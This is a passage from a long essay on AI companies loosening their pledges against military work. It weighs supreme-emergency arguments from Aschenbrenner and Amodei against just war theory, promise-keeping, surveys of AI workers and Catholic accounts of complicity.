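Most developers gave the danger from rival states only a sentence or two when they loosened their commitments. Longer versions of the argument appear elsewhere. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the most alarming one in 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his online book *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei has made a more guarded case in a series of essays since October 2024. Google's version is the briefest, a few sentences by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, defending the company's 2025 revision of its commitments.

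None of them states the whole argument step by step, but their texts together contain all the premises. Each premise bears on a question in the emergency test.

1. Advanced AI may give whoever has it a decisive military advantage. (How grave is the danger?)
2. An authoritarian state could get it first. (How near is it?)
3. That state could then end free communities or place them under permanent control. (How grave is it?)
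4. Military use of the best models by democracies lowers this risk. (Will it work?)
5. Therefore commitments that prevent such use must yield. (Is the act necessary?)

A commitment has to give way only if nothing else would achieve the same purpose, so the argument's conclusion depends on whether breaking the commitment is necessary. Even then, it remains unsettled who may declare the emergency and who is accountable for the broken promise.

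### From a lead in AI to the loss of freedom

Aschenbrenner uses "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than the best human scientists. He argues that a country can fall behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles and make up for it elsewhere, but that superintelligence is different because billions of automated researchers could make decades of progress in weapons within a few years. He illustrates the effect of such a lead with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was twenty to thirty years ahead in military technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, it lost 292 soldiers to Iraq's 20,000 or more, and 31 tanks to Iraq's 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that even a few months might be enough.

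The Gulf War shows how much a lead of decades in weapons helps, but not that a lead of a year or two in AI would produce one that large. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that nobody knows how much friction would slow things down. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei makes a similar comparison, between Second World War Marines and medieval swordsmen, but he is describing a country three years behind.

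Aschenbrenner disputes the objection that nobody can conquer a country with nuclear weapons. He argues that better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and robot-run factories could build thousands of interceptors. Amodei is less sure in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He thinks powerful AI might locate submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches. He also imagines a country succumbing to surveillance and propaganda without ever reaching a clear point at which a nuclear response would make sense. He concedes that none of this may be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

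Both men fear China most. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought it could make good enough chips, outbuild the United States in electricity and steal the remaining secrets from poorly guarded American laboratories. He noted that over the previous decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, instead describes chips as the bottleneck, citing an analysis that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. According to the paper, Chinese developers keep up through smuggled chips, data centres abroad and large-scale copying of the outputs of American models. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei puts American companies "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models".

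A small gap matters so much to these writers because they expect AI to build better AI. Amodei warns of a "runaway advantage", in which the leader uses each generation of models to design the next and nobody can catch up. He wrote in January that AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields might be one or two years away. In September, he added in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was now helping to build its successors. This is the best support for the claim that the danger is near, because it describes something already happening.

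Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. The fear of permanent control comes from the possibility that AI could remove this limit. Aschenbrenner describes robotic police and soldiers who obey one leader, which would end coups and popular uprisings. Amodei describes a government that reads all of a country's communications and breaks up dissent before it grows.

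Aschenbrenner also explains why someone who doubts the virtue of Western governments should care. He says he believes in freedom and democracy "because I don't know what the right values are". He wants to preserve societies' ability to find and correct their mistakes, which permanent rule by anyone would destroy. A reader can accept this argument without thinking that the United States is good or that its wars are just.

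### Why the military needs the models

These essays say more about the danger than about why it justifies military contracts. Amodei gives the clearest reason. He argues that people who hope for countermeasures forget that drones can stop other drones, and cyberdefence can stop cyberattacks, only if the AI behind them is comparably powerful. He concludes that democracies need the tools to defeat autocracies and writes, "I simply don't think there is any other way". He gives this as Anthropic's reason for supplying American and allied defence agencies. His examples of democracies under attack are Ukraine, which Russia invaded, and Taiwan, which faces cyberattacks.

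By June 2026 he had made the programme more specific. A coalition of democracies would pool intelligence, AI-led cyberdefences, AI-powered drones and computing power for classified work. He also accepted that there is a legitimate case for fully autonomous weapons against foreign adversaries, with a ban on their use at home.

In its paper, Anthropic gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026 that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to it and could have used it against American infrastructure. The company also says that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that a government can field a new capability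 in "weeks, not years". If that is right, an army without its own country's best models could fall behind quickly.

Aschenbrenner also wants a lead for the sake of safety. He thinks developers may need to pause for six months during very rapid progress to make sure they can control their systems, which they could do with a lead of two years but would not dare to do with a lead of two months. Amodei has since given up a little of his company's lead in this way by delaying the training of its next model for at least six weeks. Soon after Google's revision, Hassabis expressed the same worry, saying that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). But this reason supports keeping the lead, which a company could do without selling anything to a military. Amodei himself calls blocking the sale of chips to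 China perhaps the most important action available, and none of the three policies that Anthropic's paper recommends involves military contracts.

An agreement with China would make the whole effort unnecessary, but Aschenbrenner finds a treaty "fanciful". Cold War arms control worked, he argues, because each side kept thousands of warheads, so cheating gained little. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win with one secret crash programme, and no government could trust the others. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win.

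Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees about the order. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown first. But if the talks failed and China kept racing, he would want the United States to resume research as slowly as it could "without losing to China". So someone can reject Aschenbrenner's strategy entirely and still accept that an authoritarian state must not get there first.

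### Conquest, lasting domination and the loss of a lead

These writers move freely between three dangers that differ greatly in severity. One is conquest, in which another state uses AI to defeat a democracy by force. Another is lasting domination, in which a government uses AI to make its rule over its own people, or over others, impossible to end. The mildest is the loss of the American lead, in which Chinese models match or pass American ones and the United States loses influence as a result.

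Conquest best fits Walzer's idea of a supreme emergency, since a defeated people could lose its political life for good. The argument from conquest assumes that a state able to conquer others would do so. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, published in the magazine Current Affairs, attacks Amodei on this point, arguing that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and does not make it a threat to others. Amodei does say that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the Chinese government's intentions, and relies on its record at home, its stated aim of taking Taiwan and the general history of dictators. The evidence for hostility towards Taiwan is strong, but it does not by itself show that China would try to conquer the United States.

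Lasting domination inside China would be a catastrophe for a fifth of humanity, but it would not threaten the survival of any democracy. It could at most justify a rescue, and a company does not rescue anyone in China by arming American forces. Amodei sees some connection, since he wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside" and thinks a dominant coalition could limit abuses elsewhere. He also points out that rival powers with equally good AI might each crush their own populations, so a stable balance between states would not remove this danger. That is true, but it means that arming one side would not remove it either.

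The bad future in Anthropic's paper consists mainly of the loss of America's lead in AI. By 2028 Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, Beijing's hackers have got further into critical infrastructure, and cheap Chinese data centres serve much of the poorer world. Anthropic expects this to shift the military balance in China's favour, but no country conquers a democracy in the scenario. By Walzer's standard, this is closer to the loss of a province than to communal death.

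Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, whereas Anthropic expects an ongoing contest for advantage. Aschenbrenner's case depends on a finish line, a point after which nobody can catch up. Without one, the contest would continue for as long as states compete, and an exception based on it would have no natural end.

Losing the lead in AI is as grave as conquest only if AI enters runaway self-improvement. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in one model becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics should matter so little. The proposed answer is that self-improvement could make a small lead grow without limit, so a country slightly behind at the wrong moment would stay behind forever. If the growth levels off,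 or rivals can copy the results within a year, those other factors still matter and losing the lead is a serious but ordinary strategic setback.

### How far each writer goes

Few AI developers use the words "supreme emergency", and none of these writers rests his case on them. Aschenbrenner comes closest to making that argument. He says that "the free world's very survival" will be at stake, and thinks that the decisive period might arrive around 2027 and coincide with a world war. He writes that American developers "have a duty to work with the intelligence community and the military", and adds, "It's not pretty". That could be an admission that the work involves some wrong, but a duty is normally something one is right to do. He never mentions guilt or amends, and he had no commitment of his own to break.

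Amodei's language has grown stronger over time. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he called AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate" and proposed, as his "current guess", that a coalition of democracies should seek "robust military superiority" while sharing the benefits of AI with countries that joined it. By 2026 he was writing about a possible global totalitarian dictatorship and the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies.

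That covers the gravity of the danger, but Amodei is more careful about its imminence, the other of Walzer's two criteria. In his January essay, he warned against the attitude that no action is too extreme when the fate of humanity is at stake. He wrote that more drastic steps by governments should wait for stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger than we have today". He was discussing how to regulate AI, not how to arm anyone, but he did not think the evidence of imminence was there yet. In June he declared that the risks had arrived, but he meant dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, and he asked for mandatory testing of models. He also holds that some limits on military and surveillance use must survive even the struggle with autocracies, so he accepts the argument's conclusion only in part.

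Google does not claim there is an emergency. Hassabis and Manyika write that democracies should lead in AI, "guided by core values like freedom, equality, and respect for human rights", and that like-minded companies and governments should work together. They do not describe an attack or mention survival, and they refer to national security in the same sentence as global growth. One of their criteria for judging projects is whether the work would need custom research or could rely on widely available technology. This is partly a question of replaceability, or how likely another supplier would be to do the same work if Google refused. Google could weigh benefits and drawbacks this way without an emergency. Google's defence may be good, but it does not have the support that Aschenbrenner's gets from claiming an emergency.

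### The version that is hardest to answer

The most defensible form of the argument is more modest than Aschenbrenner's. It requires only a real chance that, within a few years, self-improving AI will let one state pull ahead permanently, and that this could be a state whose people cannot remove their rulers. It does not depend on predicting an invasion or a Chinese victory.

Walzer's complaint that Churchill acted at the first minute and not the last makes sense in a war where people can see the last minute coming, because armies have lost battles and the enemy is preparing to land. With AI, one side might gain a decisive lead inside its data centres before anyone outside noticed. Amodei's remark that there may be no clear moment for a nuclear response applies here too. A developer that waits until the danger is obvious may be too late to help. On this view, a threat should count as near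 if the last chance to prevent it will soon pass, even if the harm itself is years away.

Breaking a promise is usually a far smaller wrong than the killing Walzer had in mind, so an uncertain danger might be enough to justify it. If the company breaks its promise and the danger turns out to be imaginary, it has let down its staff and customers and given some soldiers better software. Keeping the promise when the danger is real could be a worse mistake, because there may be no chance to correct it.

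This version supports an exception for uses that help defend a democracy against a foreign power. It does not support dropping limits on surveillance at home, since that would risk the same permanent domination in another way. It also fits a narrow exception much better than deleting a whole list of prohibited uses, as Google did.

To defeat this argument, an opponent has to show either that one company's refusal would make no real difference to who gets ahead, or that a promise of this kind should be kept even if breaking it would make a difference. It is not enough to point out that no attack is imminent. Nor is it enough to list American misdeeds, because Aschenbrenner did not assume that the United States was innocent when he appealed to the correction of mistakes.

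## The case that military work for a democracy is no wrong

Some people think a company that helps a democracy's armed forces does nothing wrong and so needs no excuse, however close China is. They reject the emergency argument's premise that loosening a commitment is a wrong, which a great enough danger might excuse. A shipyard that builds a frigate for its own navy does not claim that an emergency forced it to, and on this view Google and OpenAI had no need to mention rivals.

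### Self-defence and the laws of war

Just war theory, the main Western tradition of thought about when and how to fight, allows a state to use force against an aggressor and to help other states under attack. It lets soldiers attack enemy soldiers but not aim at civilians, and any harm to civilians that they foresee must be in proportion to the military gain. The law of armed conflict has much the same rules. According to the theory, a soldier who kills an enemy soldier within those rules in a defensive war does no wrong, so he bears no guilt.

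The supreme emergency argument therefore has a narrow use. Walzer used it to ask whether Britain could justifiably bomb German cities, but nobody needed it to justify shooting down German bombers over Kent. A developer whose models help a democracy repel an attack has more in common with the people who built the fighters than with those who planned the raids on cities.

The comparison would fail if AI weapons were evil in themselves, as many people think chemical and biological weapons are. In *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, Pfaff (2020), a professor at the US Army War College, considers this possibility and takes one objection especially seriously. A machine may kill the wrong person even though its designers, makers and operators all did their jobs properly. Nobody would then be responsible, and rules die out when nobody has to answer for breaking them. Pfaff would narrow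 this gap in responsibility by giving each of these people a defined share, though he concedes that nobody would answer for some errors. He still does not think the weapons are evil in themselves. Following the legal scholar Geoffrey Corn, he points out that the rules of war restrain armies but also permit states to defend themselves and others. Where no operator can step in, Pfaff would let commanders use a system only if they can trust it to do at least as well as human soldiers.

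Anthropic's position is compatible with this. Amodei calls partially autonomous weapons, such as those in use in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy". His worry about the reliability of fully autonomous weapons is close to Pfaff's condition.

However, armies do things that the right of self-defence does not cover. In *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues mention the allegation that American forces used Claude, through Palantir's software, in the January 2026 raid that seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. That raid is hard to describe as a response to an attack. Just war theorists have traditionally not blamed soldiers for fighting in an unjust war if they follow the rules of war, partly because soldiers have little choice. That reason applies less to a company, which has lawyers, time to think and a choice about whether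 to sign a contract.

A defender of military work can answer that nobody can equip an army only for its just wars. On this view, the test is whether the army as a whole protects a free country whose voters can remove a government that misuses it. Someone who thinks the United States mostly fights unjust wars will not accept this, but that disagreement is about American foreign policy and would apply to the frigate too.

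### The law as the limit

Defence officials also argue that the law already governs what they do and, according to Dorsey and colleagues, that a private company should not override a use that domestic and international law allow. The argument has some democratic appeal because voters can replace the legislators who make the law but not the head of an AI company.

Amodei replies that the law lags behind AI, and his example is the personal data that the government can buy without a warrant. He notes that the intelligence agencies have acknowledged privacy concerns about the practice and that members of both parties in Congress oppose it. The example supports his point because a practical limit used to protect people where no statute did. Any single record reveals little, and combining millions of them into a portrait of each person took more analysts than any agency had. AI removes that limit,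 so the same legal permission now allows something that legislators never considered.

Dorsey and colleagues extend the point to war. They write that few rules deal specifically with military AI and that the United States opposes new ones as barriers to innovation, so they think officials who appeal to existing law are exploiting a gap. They also ask who gets to interpret the law when a government and a company read it differently.

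One answer is that Congress should fill gaps in the law, and that a company that dislikes the law should campaign to change it. This is a good answer to a company that claims authority over military operations, but it is weaker against one that only declines to sell. A law that allows the government to do something does not oblige anyone to help, and Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could go to another supplier. The answer would be stronger if one company controlled a capability that the government could get nowhere else.

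The case that military work is no wrong is much stronger for combat abroad than for surveillance at home. The law of armed conflict largely concerns results, such as who dies and for what military gain, so it still applies when the tools change, although Dorsey and colleagues think it is unclear how commanders can meet its demands when algorithms help to choose targets. The rules on bought data concern how the data is collected, so a new method of analysis can fall outside them entirely. Self-defence does not justify this surveillance either, because the people in the data have attacked nobody.

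### What refusing costs

Refusing to supply an army can lead to more deaths, even if it seems the morally safer choice. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 book chapter, Filler describes a commander who could use an AI tool that is more precise and tightly constrained but less proven. He instead chooses a human process that is more predictable but slower or worse at telling targets from bystanders. If more civilians or friendly soldiers die as a result, Filler thinks the commander "does not preserve moral innocence by abstention" and has accepted avoidable deaths to keep himself morally safe.

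Alexander Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, made a similar claim about suppliers in 2020, writing that anyone who asks people to put themselves in harm's way has a duty to give them what they need for the job.

Both arguments assume that the tool is better, but it may not be. Pfaff describes software that recommended routes for American convoys in Iraq on the basis of past attacks. Convoys had stopped using one road because it was among the most dangerous in the area. Since nobody was there to attack, the software came to rate the road as one of the safer ones. It sent a convoy down the road, and an attack killed soldiers. Filler himself says that a simple, predictable system may be ethically preferable to an advanced one that nobody understands.

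Filler's commander also differs from a software company in that he is in charge of the operation and owes a duty to his troops and to the civilians nearby. A company has no such duty to people it will never command or meet, and whether anyone dies because it refuses depends on whether another supplier steps in. The possible deaths give the company reason to think hard before refusing, but refusing is not a dereliction in the way the commander's choice might be.

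Filler also believes that wrong is done in war. He thinks every option open to a commander leaves a moral remainder, including using the better tool. His view supports the claim that refusal has a moral downside, but it does not show that the supplier's hands are clean.

### Where the wrong could lie

If loosening a commitment is wrong, the wrong could be the harm the system does, the company's complicity in that harm, or the broken promise. Under just war theory, enemy soldiers are not wronged when a democracy uses a model to kill them in a lawful fight against an aggressor. Neither are civilians whose deaths are unintended and proportionate, though Neu argues that such deaths still dirty the hands of those who foresee them. The company can be complicit in a wrong only if the harm is one, and some people give the risk of such complicity as a reason to refuse the work altogether.

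Both charges are against military work itself, so they would apply equally to a company that had never published a rule about weapons. If the work is not wrong, the only wrong a company could commit by loosening such a rule is breaking its word.

### A published pledge as a promise

The person who receives an ordinary promise can waive it, but the person who made it cannot cancel it by changing his mind. Meta's ban on military use of Llama and OpenAI's old usage policies are rules for customers. The customer promises the company not to use the model for war, so the company can waive the promise, as Meta did for American agencies. The limits in Anthropic's Pentagon contract work the same way, which is why the Pentagon had to ask Anthropic to lift them. By contrast, Google's 2018 list named things that Google itself would not design or deploy, so Google could not release itself from those commitments.

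A rule for customers can still reassure other people. Someone who read OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare" could reasonably infer that OpenAI would not sell to an army. But companies often revise their terms of use, and most readers know that.

Google's employees have the best claim to have received a promise. In their 2018 letter about Project Maven, they told Pichai that "Google should not be in the business of war" (Aiken, Kagan and Page, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, 2020). Google responded by publishing its list and letting its Maven contract lapse, and employees who stayed had some reason to see the list as part of the terms on which they stayed. The general public has a weaker claim, because it asked for nothing and gave nothing in return. The people with the most to gain from the list were those a future weapon might kill,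 but their claim not to be killed unjustly does not depend on a company web page and is far stronger than any claim that does.

It is harder to tell how many people relied on the list. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune (2026) that people who work on general-purpose technology do not necessarily expect to find themselves at a defence contractor. Sofia Liguori's case fits that description. She joined Google DeepMind in 2023, when the list was still in force, and worked on routing power through electrical grids. According to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, she stopped work the day after Google announced its classified Pentagon contract in April 2026, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. But she had been attracted by DeepMind's reputation as a research-oriented place, and her doubts had begun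 with Project Nimbus, a contract to supply Israel that the list had not prevented. She seems to have relied on that reputation, of which the list was at most one part.

Alex Turner, another former DeepMind researcher, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that powerful people and institutions "failed to keep their AI ethics promises under pressure". Most recruits probably give such promises less attention. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) asked computer science students in Canada and the United States to rank six considerations in choosing a job. On average, the students ranked pay first and ethical concerns last.

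Nobody was in a good position to release Google from its promise. Its directors and shareholders are on the side that made the promise, and the government was not a party to it. Current staff could have agreed to release Google, perhaps by a vote, but there is no sign that Google asked them. The hundreds who wrote to Pichai in 2026 wanted the company to refuse classified work. Google's best defence is that in 2018 it said it would adapt its approach as it learned. That plausibly allowed Google to refine the list, but calling the principles "concrete standards" would have had little point if Google could also delete it.

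Google could also say that the list only described its policy and promised nothing. A shop that has always closed on Sundays may start opening on them, and it owes its customers only a sign on the door. On this view, a company need only give honest notice that names what is changing and leaves people time to act on it. Google's 2025 announcement mentioned neither weapons nor surveillance, and OpenAI announced nothing in January 2024, so both fell short of even this lenient standard. Turner also reports that Hassabis insisted that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". That may be accurate if he meant the 2025 text, but it would mislead anyone who remembered the 2018 one.

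OpenAI was more open in 2026, when it published new wording in February and again in July, but the February notice came only after the deal. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal, and Fortune (2026) quoted her as saying that the limits on surveillance and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got". Publishing the terms afterwards does not answer her complaint, which was about haste. She had little ground to accuse OpenAI of breaking its promise not to do military work, because she joined in November 2024, ten months after the company dropped its ban.

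A genuine promise can justifiably be broken for reasons short of a national emergency. Someone who misses lunch with a friend to help at a road accident has a good reason, but owes the friend an explanation and perhaps another lunch. So if Google made a promise, it needed a weighty reason to break it, but did not need to show that the country's survival was at stake. However, people seek pledges like Google's because they expect the company to come under pressure later, so a reason that the company could foresee when it made the pledge counts for less. China had announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, so Google could foresee competition when it wrote its list. Google also cited the growth of AI into a general-purpose technology, which is a better reason because it had changed more since 2018.

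### What AI professionals think of defence work

Four surveys suggest that most of the developers' staff do not think defence work is plainly wrong. If they did, that would at least be awkward for the view that the work is innocent. Aiken and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), emailed about 4,000 AI professionals in 2020. The research organisation RAND surveyed software engineers in 2021, and CSET later compared the two sets of results. Bowne (2023), a lawyer in the US armed forces, surveyed decision-makers at AI firms for a doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*. Abdalla and colleagues asked their students about military work.

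| Survey | Who answered | Number of answers | More favourable | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aiken and colleagues | Staff with AI skills at US companies | 160 (4% response) | 38% positive about Pentagon-funded AI projects, nearly 40% neutral | Under a quarter negative |
| RAND, as reported by CSET | Engineers at big technology firms and defence contractors, and graduates of top universities | 1,178 (1.1% response) | Most comfortable with a wide variety of military uses | 71% uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised |
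| Bowne | Decision-makers at AI firms | About 110 | 65% comfortable with lethal use of their product | 11% uncomfortable |
| Abdalla and colleagues | Final-year students and recent graduates | 90, out of 129 in the whole survey | 48% unconcerned about military use of their labour | 30% concerned or strongly concerned |

These samples are small or have very low response rates, and people with strong feelings may have been more or less likely to reply. The first three surveys also predate the 2026 dispute. Bowne's respondents ran or represented firms, and 79% of them agreed or strongly agreed that the Pentagon was an attractive customer, so we can learn little about engineers from their answers.

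Respondents' willingness to work on a contract depended heavily on its purpose. Aiken and colleagues described a hypothetical contract to each respondent and varied what it was for. Of those asked about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with 42% of those asked about making soldiers more effective with augmented reality headsets. Only about twenty people saw each version, but the gap is large. *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* (Edwards 2022) reports that nearly 90% of respondents to the RAND survey thought military force justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies. At least a third of the respondents at three large software firms were nevertheless uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. Many people in the industry thus seem to accept the right of self-defence while remaining uneasy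 about some weapons that a defender might use.

The emergency argument appeals mostly to people who already had no objection to military work. When Aiken and colleagues asked what would make people more willing to take on Pentagon work, a growing threat from foreign adversaries appealed to 40% of those who already felt positive about such work, but to only 9% of those who felt negative.

The organised protests of 2026 suggest otherwise. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reported that two coalitions of workers, including staff of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, had asked their companies to refuse the Pentagon unrestricted use of AI. But protesters are not a representative sample of the workforce. These protesters were also asking for limits on the work, so someone comfortable with most defence projects could have joined them.

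### Which changes need an emergency

If this case is right, most of what the developers did needs no emergency defence. When OpenAI dropped "military and warfare" and kept its ban on weapons, it owed people a clear announcement, but it did not need to show that the country was in danger. Meta's customers owed it to Meta to follow its rule, so Meta was free to waive it. Anthropic never gave up its two limits, and supplying Claude for intelligence analysis and planning is ordinary defence work. Google has more to justify because it had made its pledge in response to its own staff. It needed a serious reason for the change and owed them a plain explanation, but it did not need a supreme emergency either.

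Military work needs an emergency defence when it would otherwise be wrong. Examples are mass surveillance of a democracy's own citizens and supplying a weapon that cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Work under OpenAI's July 2026 rules comes close to needing such a defence because the rules allow weapons that choose their own targets within limits that people have set. Filler thinks that a commander who authorises such a weapon keeps full responsibility and delegates only the execution. On his view, the rules are acceptable as long as the weapon also meets Pfaff's standard of doing at least as well as human soldiers. If it does not, a lawful use does not make supplying it right. A company that signs a contract for any lawful use agrees to support both innocent work and wrongs the law has not yet forbidden, before it knows which it will be asked to do.

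## The case that the commitments hold even in an emergency

Someone can believe that an authoritarian state might gain a lasting lead in AI and still think that developers should keep their commitments. Amodei takes this view of the two limits he refused to give up, and some of the people who left Google in 2026 apply it to Google's agreement with the Pentagon. Some who hold this view think that certain acts are wrong however great the danger. Others think that a supplier shares responsibility for what its customers do, or that a promise made with emergencies in mind is worth little if an emergency cancels it.

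### Prohibitions without exceptions

Coady begins his case for an absolute ban on killing civilians by charging Walzer with inconsistency. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer lets states override the ban in order to survive. In a 2004 article that Primoratz discusses, Coady asked why the same exception should not cover insurgents, who can also act for a people facing destruction, "huge corporations" that support many livelihoods, or individuals in desperate situations. The argument from supreme emergency persuades people because hardly anyone can use it, which Coady calls its "rarity value", and each new claimant reduces that value. He concludes that either many kinds of agent may claim the exception or nobody may, and he prefers the second option.

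Large corporations now appeal to something like an emergency, although they cite their country's survival rather than their own. Primoratz agrees with Coady that stateless peoples should have the same standing as states, but he thinks it may be possible to exclude corporations and individuals without inconsistency.

The philosopher Stephen Nathanson rejects the exception because it is vague. Walzer sometimes describes the danger as a threat to "everything decent in our lives" and sometimes as the enslavement or extermination of a nation. Anyone frightened enough can claim that the looser description applies. Nathanson thinks many Americans would have found "supreme emergency" an apt phrase after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that Osama bin Laden's supporters probably saw Western culture as a similar threat. The stricter description is clear, but in his view it does not fit Britain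 early in the Second World War, the case for which Walzer developed the idea.

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Coady answers the common charge that absolutists are rigid by arguing that most moral theories are rigid about something. Utilitarians, for example, never make an exception to the rule that one should bring about the best outcome. He finds it more plausible that murder and torture are always wrong than that this rule always holds. This is a fair answer to the charge, but it doesn't show that absolutists are rigid about the right things.

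Primoratz stops just short of absolutism. On his "moral disaster" view, only the need to prevent the extermination of an entire people, or its violent expulsion from its land, can justify deliberate attacks on civilians. He finds Walzer's talk of a threat to morality itself unintelligible, since even prisoners and guards in Nazi and Soviet camps still made moral judgments. He does not think the loss of a state's independence is grave enough to justify such attacks. He also excludes enslavement, because it is less terrible than extermination and because enslaved people can still hope for freedom.

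Primoratz is also stricter than Walzer about evidence. Walzer lets a leader gamble on an attack that might work when nothing else will. Primoratz objects that this takes the enormity of the threat seriously but not the enormity of the killing. He writes that "we must desist" unless we have very strong reasons to believe that the attack will succeed and that nothing else would.

The case for a geopolitical emergency falls well short of this standard. Losing the lead in AI is not close to a moral disaster, and conquest usually ends a state's independence without destroying or expelling its people. Lasting domination is harder to dismiss. Primoratz does not count enslavement as a moral disaster, partly because it can end, but Aschenbrenner and Amodei fear that AI could make it permanent. If they are right, that reason fails, though Primoratz could still say that extermination is worse. But both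 writers admit they are quite uncertain about what AI will make possible, and Primoratz holds that uncertainty counts against making an exception.

However, Coady and Primoratz are writing about killing civilians, and the developers' decisions mostly concern promises. According to Coady, Kant thought that promises were absolute, but few philosophers now agree. An absolutist defence of the commitments therefore has to rest on what they forbid, not on a company having made them. It can support refusing to help kill innocent people, and perhaps refusing to supply weapons that kill without human judgment, but not the whole of Google's old ban on weapons, which would have covered a missile that a country under attack fired at enemy tanks.

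### Losing what the community defends

Walzer values a community's survival partly because of the way of life it hands down. But if a people's principles are part of that way of life, giving them up destroys some of what the emergency measure was supposed to save. Coady draws a related lesson from Hanna Levy-Haas's Belsen diary, that the loss of moral integrity can be part of the ruin.

The objection is strongest against surveillance. A democracy that monitors its whole population to stay ahead of a state that does the same loses something it was trying to protect, even if it wins. Amodei's reason for refusing the Pentagon on surveillance was similar.

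The argument works less well against weapons. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, said on a podcast from the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, that talk of protecting democracy with AI drones is mainly marketing. In her view, only political work can safeguard democracy, and war tends to harm it because decisions made in a crisis leave little room for oversight or debate. That is a good reason to distrust such talk. But a country has to survive to do that political work, and Schwarz accepts that drones have helped Ukraine hold off a much stronger enemy. Weapons can damage a democracy, as wartime secrecy does, without being incompatible with it in the way that mass surveillance is.

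### What a supplier shares in

A company can be complicit only if its customer does something wrong. In March 2026, fourteen scholars filing as Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) submitted a brief supporting Anthropic in a federal appeals court in Washington. They argued that both uses the company had refused would be wrong, whether or not they were legal.

Their argument about weapons comes from just war theory. Before using force, a person must judge whether it is proportionate to the military goal and whether it spares people who are not fighting. The scholars call these judgments prudential, "not mere pattern matching", and conclude that a weapon that selects and attacks its own targets can never meet the conditions of a just war. They would oppose such a weapon even if it were perfectly reliable, whereas Amodei objects mainly to weapons that are unreliable today, and Pfaff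 would accept one that did at least as well as human soldiers. The scholars would presumably also reject OpenAI's July 2026 rules, which require people to set the conditions for an attack but not to decide on each attack.

They object to surveillance partly because they think a government violates human dignity when it treats private relationships as a source of data. They also appeal to subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that the most local competent body should make a decision, because mass surveillance moves power from families, towns and states to a remote central authority. They accept that privacy is not an absolute right, but think surveillance of a whole population clearly goes too far.

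The brief doesn't explain how a supplier comes to share in these wrongs. Charles Camosy, a moral theologian who helped write it, went further in an interview, the Catholic University of America's *Autonomous Weapons vs. Moral Agents*. He said producers and distributors have an ongoing moral relationship to what they make and how people use it. His example was a Catholic hospital whose pharmacy dispenses contraceptive pills for medical reasons. He said the hospital has to make sure patients take them for those reasons, and should refuse if a government contract requires it to prescribe them as birth control. He conceded that a corporation is not a person in the full moral sense, and placed the responsibility on the people who lead it and work for it.

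A reader who has no objection to contraception can still follow the analogy, but it fails in one respect, because a hospital can ask a patient why she needs the pills, while a developer whose model runs on a classified network may never find out what officers asked it to do. If Camosy is right that a supplier must keep track of how people use its product, a developer that won't be able to do this must settle the limits on use before it signs a contract.

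Catholic moral theology also has a more exact account of complicity, which 50 Catholic Theologians and Ethicists (2016) used in an unrelated brief to the US Supreme Court. Someone who helps a wrongdoer cooperates formally if he shares the wrongdoer's aim, and materially if he does not. Formal cooperation in a wrong is never permissible, but material cooperation can be, depending on how directly the helper contributes, how serious the wrong is and how good a reason he has.

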